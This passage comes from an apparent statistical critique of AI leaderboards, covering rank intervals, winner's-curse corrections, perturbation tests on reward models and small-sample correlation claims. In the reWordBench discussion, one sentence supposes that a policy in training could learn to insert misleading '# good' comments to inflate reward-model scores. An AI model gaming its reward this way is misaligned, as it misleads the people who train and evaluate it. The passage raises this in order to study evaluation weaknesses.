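Resampling is the other way to get an interval. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, apply it to public leaderboards of language models. On SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 software tasks and 173 entries, it works like this:

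1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats.
2. Score every model on this same set of tasks and rank the models.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and count how often each model takes each place.
4. Cut off the best tenth and the worst tenth of a model's places. What remains is its 80% rank interval.

Using the same tasks for every model preserves the benefit of pairing. For RewardBench 2, one would draw prompts separately within each domain so the domains keep their relative sizes.

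The ordinary version of this method, the bootstrap, draws as many tasks as the benchmark has. It goes wrong when models are truly tied. Suppose two equally good models differ by one point on the benchmark through luck. Every resample starts from that one-point lead as if it were real, so the lucky model comes out ahead too often. Drawing fewer tasks makes the resamples noisier, and the lucky lead then matters less. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks in only 66% of cases when some models were tied, compared with 98% when none were. Their own intervals managed at least 98% in both situations. (A tied model has several true ranks, and an interval had to include all of them.)

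On SWE-bench Verified, two entries share first place with 79.2%. Each stayed first in about 30% of the resamples, and the third-place entry came first in 26%. Both leaders have an 80% rank interval from 1st to 6th. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in the leading tier, meaning that the entries' intervals all share at least one rank. With 95% intervals, the tier grows to 24.

Neither paper tested reward models. Their data come from general leaderboards of language models, including AlpacaEval, and from TabArena, which compares methods for predicting values in tables. The papers' methods can be used on any test that scores all models on the same items, but the interval widths they report do not carry over.

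### The leader is partly lucky

The top-ranked model on a noisy test is probably good and probably also lucky, so its score tends to overstate its true ability. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Picking the best of several seeds has the same effect, but here the selection is among different models. If the nine neighbours on RewardBench 2 were equally good, the highest score among them would be about 1.6 points too high on average if their errors were independent, and about 1.2 points too high if the errors had a correlation of 0.5.

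Resampling can estimate how much luck inflates the top score. In each resample, Xu and colleagues take the model in first place and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score in the resample. They average these differences and scale the result down, because small resamples exaggerate luck. For SWE-bench Verified, the correction is 0.9 points, which lowers the leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

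| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 77.3 | 3 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |

The correction exceeded one point on seven of the 14 benchmarks, and more than one model shared the top tier on 12 of the 14. Halving the expected overstatement requires about four times as many tasks.

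The correction was tested by ranking the models on half of the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The average error for first place was 2.4 points without the correction and 0.7 with it, so the correction removes most of the bias. It applies to a place in the ranking, not to a particular model, so it cannot identify which leaders were lucky. It also accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for the bias added when developers submit many versions and publish the best one.

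The RewardBench 2 table has a small selection effect of this kind. Malik and colleagues tested language models as judges with two prompts, one asking for the best of four answers and one asking for a rating of each, and reported whichever worked better, but they tested ordinary reward models only once.

### Changes that more prompts would not remove

Sampling noise shrinks as a test grows. Some changes in rank have other causes and would persist with a million prompts.

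Rankings can change with the weight given to each domain. In the RewardBench 2 table, Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest score in Math and the lowest in both Safety and Focus. It ranks fifth overall because each domain counts equally. If each prompt counted equally, the large Safety and Focus domains would lower it to 14th of the 21 models, by our calculation, and Gemini 2.5 Flash would fall from 7th to 20th. The top three would keep their places. Neither weighting is more correct in general, so for a developer who cares mostly about mathematics, the Math column is more useful than the overall rank.

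A model's rank in a new domain is even harder to predict. Neuhof and Benjamini also use the spread of a model's ranks across a leaderboard's tasks to construct an interval for its rank on a task the leaderboard doesn't include. With six domains, the interval has to extend from the best plausible rank in any domain to the worst. Even then, the highest coverage the method can guarantee is 71%, and only if the new domain resembles a random draw from the same population as the old ones.

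Tuning models to a benchmark can also change their rankings. Malik and colleagues compared scores on the two versions of RewardBench and found that the scores agreed less closely for other developers' models than for the ones they had trained themselves. They suspect that some developers had tuned their models to the first version.

The clearest evidence that rankings change systematically comes from reWordBench, for which Wu and colleagues altered RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. They introduced typos, paraphrased the text, translated it into Spanish and back, and put ten quotation marks on each side of it. Some changes were meant to mislead the models, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of correct code and "# good" to every line of wrong code. Of the seven classifier reward models they tested (those that output a score), the one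 that ranked first on the original items lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

That count alone doesn't prove the changes were systematic, because a new random order of seven equally good models would change the leader six times out of seven, or 24 times in 28. The size of the shifts is better evidence. When Wu and colleagues swapped the answer formats in the mathematics items, one model lost 22 points and another gained one point, a difference far larger than chance would produce.

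A developer can separate the two explanations by testing the change in the lead directly. Suppose A leads B by three points on 1,000 original prompts and trails by two points after paraphrasing, a change of five points. For each prompt, the developer subtracts A's advantage before the paraphrase from its advantage after it. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error of their average is 0.6/√1,000, or 1.9 points. The five-point change is 2.6 standard errors, too large to attribute to the choice of prompts.

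Whether the new order is better depends on the intended use. Users make typos, so a ranking that typos don't change is more useful. Few users write misleading comments in their code, but a policy in training might learn to do so if those comments raise the reward model's scores.

### Testing only the sharpest disagreements

If most prompts don't help show which of two reward models is better, evaluators can judge only the prompts that do. Luo and colleagues ran a competition that used only the ten sharpest disagreements between each pair of reward models, which cut the number of judgments from 10,000 to 450.

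The method saves fewer judgments as the number of reward models grows, because the number of pairs grows with the square of that number. With 46 reward models, it would need up to 10,350 judgments, more than the 10,000 needed to label everything once. With 113, it would need up to 63,280. The same 10,000 labels could be used for any number of reward models, including future ones. The method therefore suits a short list of finalists better than a public leaderboard.

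The method does well against a random sample of the same size, which is a fairer comparison. Luo and colleagues repeated the competition with five seeds, which changed the prompts and the language models that wrote the responses. Most reward models kept the same place or moved by one. The ranking varied much more when they chose ten response pairs at random for each pairing of reward models. That makes sense, since two reward models that agree on 80% of response pairs would differ on only about two of ten random ones. With the five sharpest disagreements per pairing, the ranking was already close to the one produced with the 100 sharpest.

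A stable ranking can still be wrong about ordinary use. Suppose reward models A and B disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 pairs, and A is right on 600 of these, which makes it two percentage points more accurate overall. If the competition uses only the ten sharpest disagreements and B is right on eight of them, B wins 8 to 2, and a new seed may well give the same result. B's win is a good reason to look for a specific weakness in A, but it does little to justify choosing B for everyday prompts.

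The agreement rates are also less informative than they look. They range from 91.6% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B to 24.9% for the leader of RewardBench 2, and average 49.9%. When two models disagree, the judge can agree with only one of them, so the average would be about 50% even if all ten models were excellent.

Luo and colleagues rescale each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1, so the result depends on the model's lowest and highest scores, a weakness they don't discuss. If a model's scores span 10 points, a one-point gap becomes 0.1. If a single strange response scores far below the rest and widens the span to 50, the same gap becomes 0.02. One outlier can therefore change which pairs count as the sharpest disagreements.

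Luo and colleagues also trained a reward model further on 4,500 selected pairs and report that its RewardBench 2 score rose from 56.8 to 59.9. But the six domain scores they give for the retrained model average only 58.0, so the gain appears to be 1.2 points. That is less than the standard error of a single score at that level, and they report no control model trained on randomly chosen pairs. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether sharp disagreements make better training data.

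### Does a higher rank mean a more useful reward model?

Developers consult a leaderboard because they expect higher-ranked reward models to give better results in use. The best evidence for this comes from best-of-N selection, where Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results across 113 reward models. The 95% interval is about 0.82 to 0.91 if the models are treated as independent, but many share training data or a base model, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. The scores predict PPO training results much less well, since those results level off among decent reward models.

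Even a correlation of 0.87 is of limited help in choosing between reward models with similar scores. It was calculated across models with a wide range of scores, and a correlation shrinks when the range narrows. Among models whose scores vary only a fifth as much, the standard formula for a restricted range predicts a correlation of about 0.33. The benchmark is useful for separating good reward models from poor ones, but someone choosing among the nine models that score near 76 would learn more from a small best-of-N test on their own prompts.

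Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, make a similar claim on much thinner evidence. Their benchmark tests whether reward models recognise what a particular user wants. It has 2,830 questions, each with a response that meets the user's personal criteria and another of similar general quality that doesn't. They used six reward models for best-of-16 selection and for PPO training of a small policy, then compared the rankings:

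| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Rank on the benchmark | Rank in best-of-16 | Rank after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 66.9% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 66.8% | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, it is

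ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

For best-of-16, the squared differences add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/210 = 0.26. For PPO, ρ is 0.37. Ma and colleagues report that two older benchmarks of personal preferences reached at most 0.09 and 0.14, and conclude that their own benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy.

Six models are too few to support that conclusion. A randomly shuffled ranking would give a correlation of 0.26 or more about a third of the time, and 0.37 or more a quarter of the time. With six models, a correlation must be at least 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. A rough 95% interval for the 0.26 is −0.70 to 0.88, which includes the values for the older benchmarks and even the 0.87 from RewardBench 2.

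Removing a single model from the table shows how fragile the result is:

| Models included | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Without InternLM2-1.8B | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Without InternLM2-7B | −0.30 | −0.10 |

Ma and colleagues defend the rankings with confidence intervals of about three points either side of each accuracy, based on the 767 to 1,074 questions in each subject area. Those intervals show how precisely they measured these six reward models. They don't show whether the pattern would hold for other reward models, a question for which the sample size is six. Even among these six, some ranks are uncertain, since third and fourth place on the benchmark are only 0.1 points apart.

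The PPO ranks may also depend on chance. The policy trained with Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on society questions, while the untrained policy scored about 0.15 and 0.14. The policies were trained without a penalty for moving away from their starting point, which makes such collapses more likely, and another seed might produce them elsewhere.

The same paper also reports NDCG, which gives most weight to the top of a ranking. The benchmark scores 0.92 for best-of-16, against 0.66 and 0.70 for the older benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with six models and the formula that Ma and colleagues use, any ranking with the right model first scores at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order, and a random ranking puts the right model first one time in six.

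A study would need about 115 reward models to detect a true correlation of 0.26 with 80% power, about 55 to detect one of 0.37, and 8 to detect one of 0.87.
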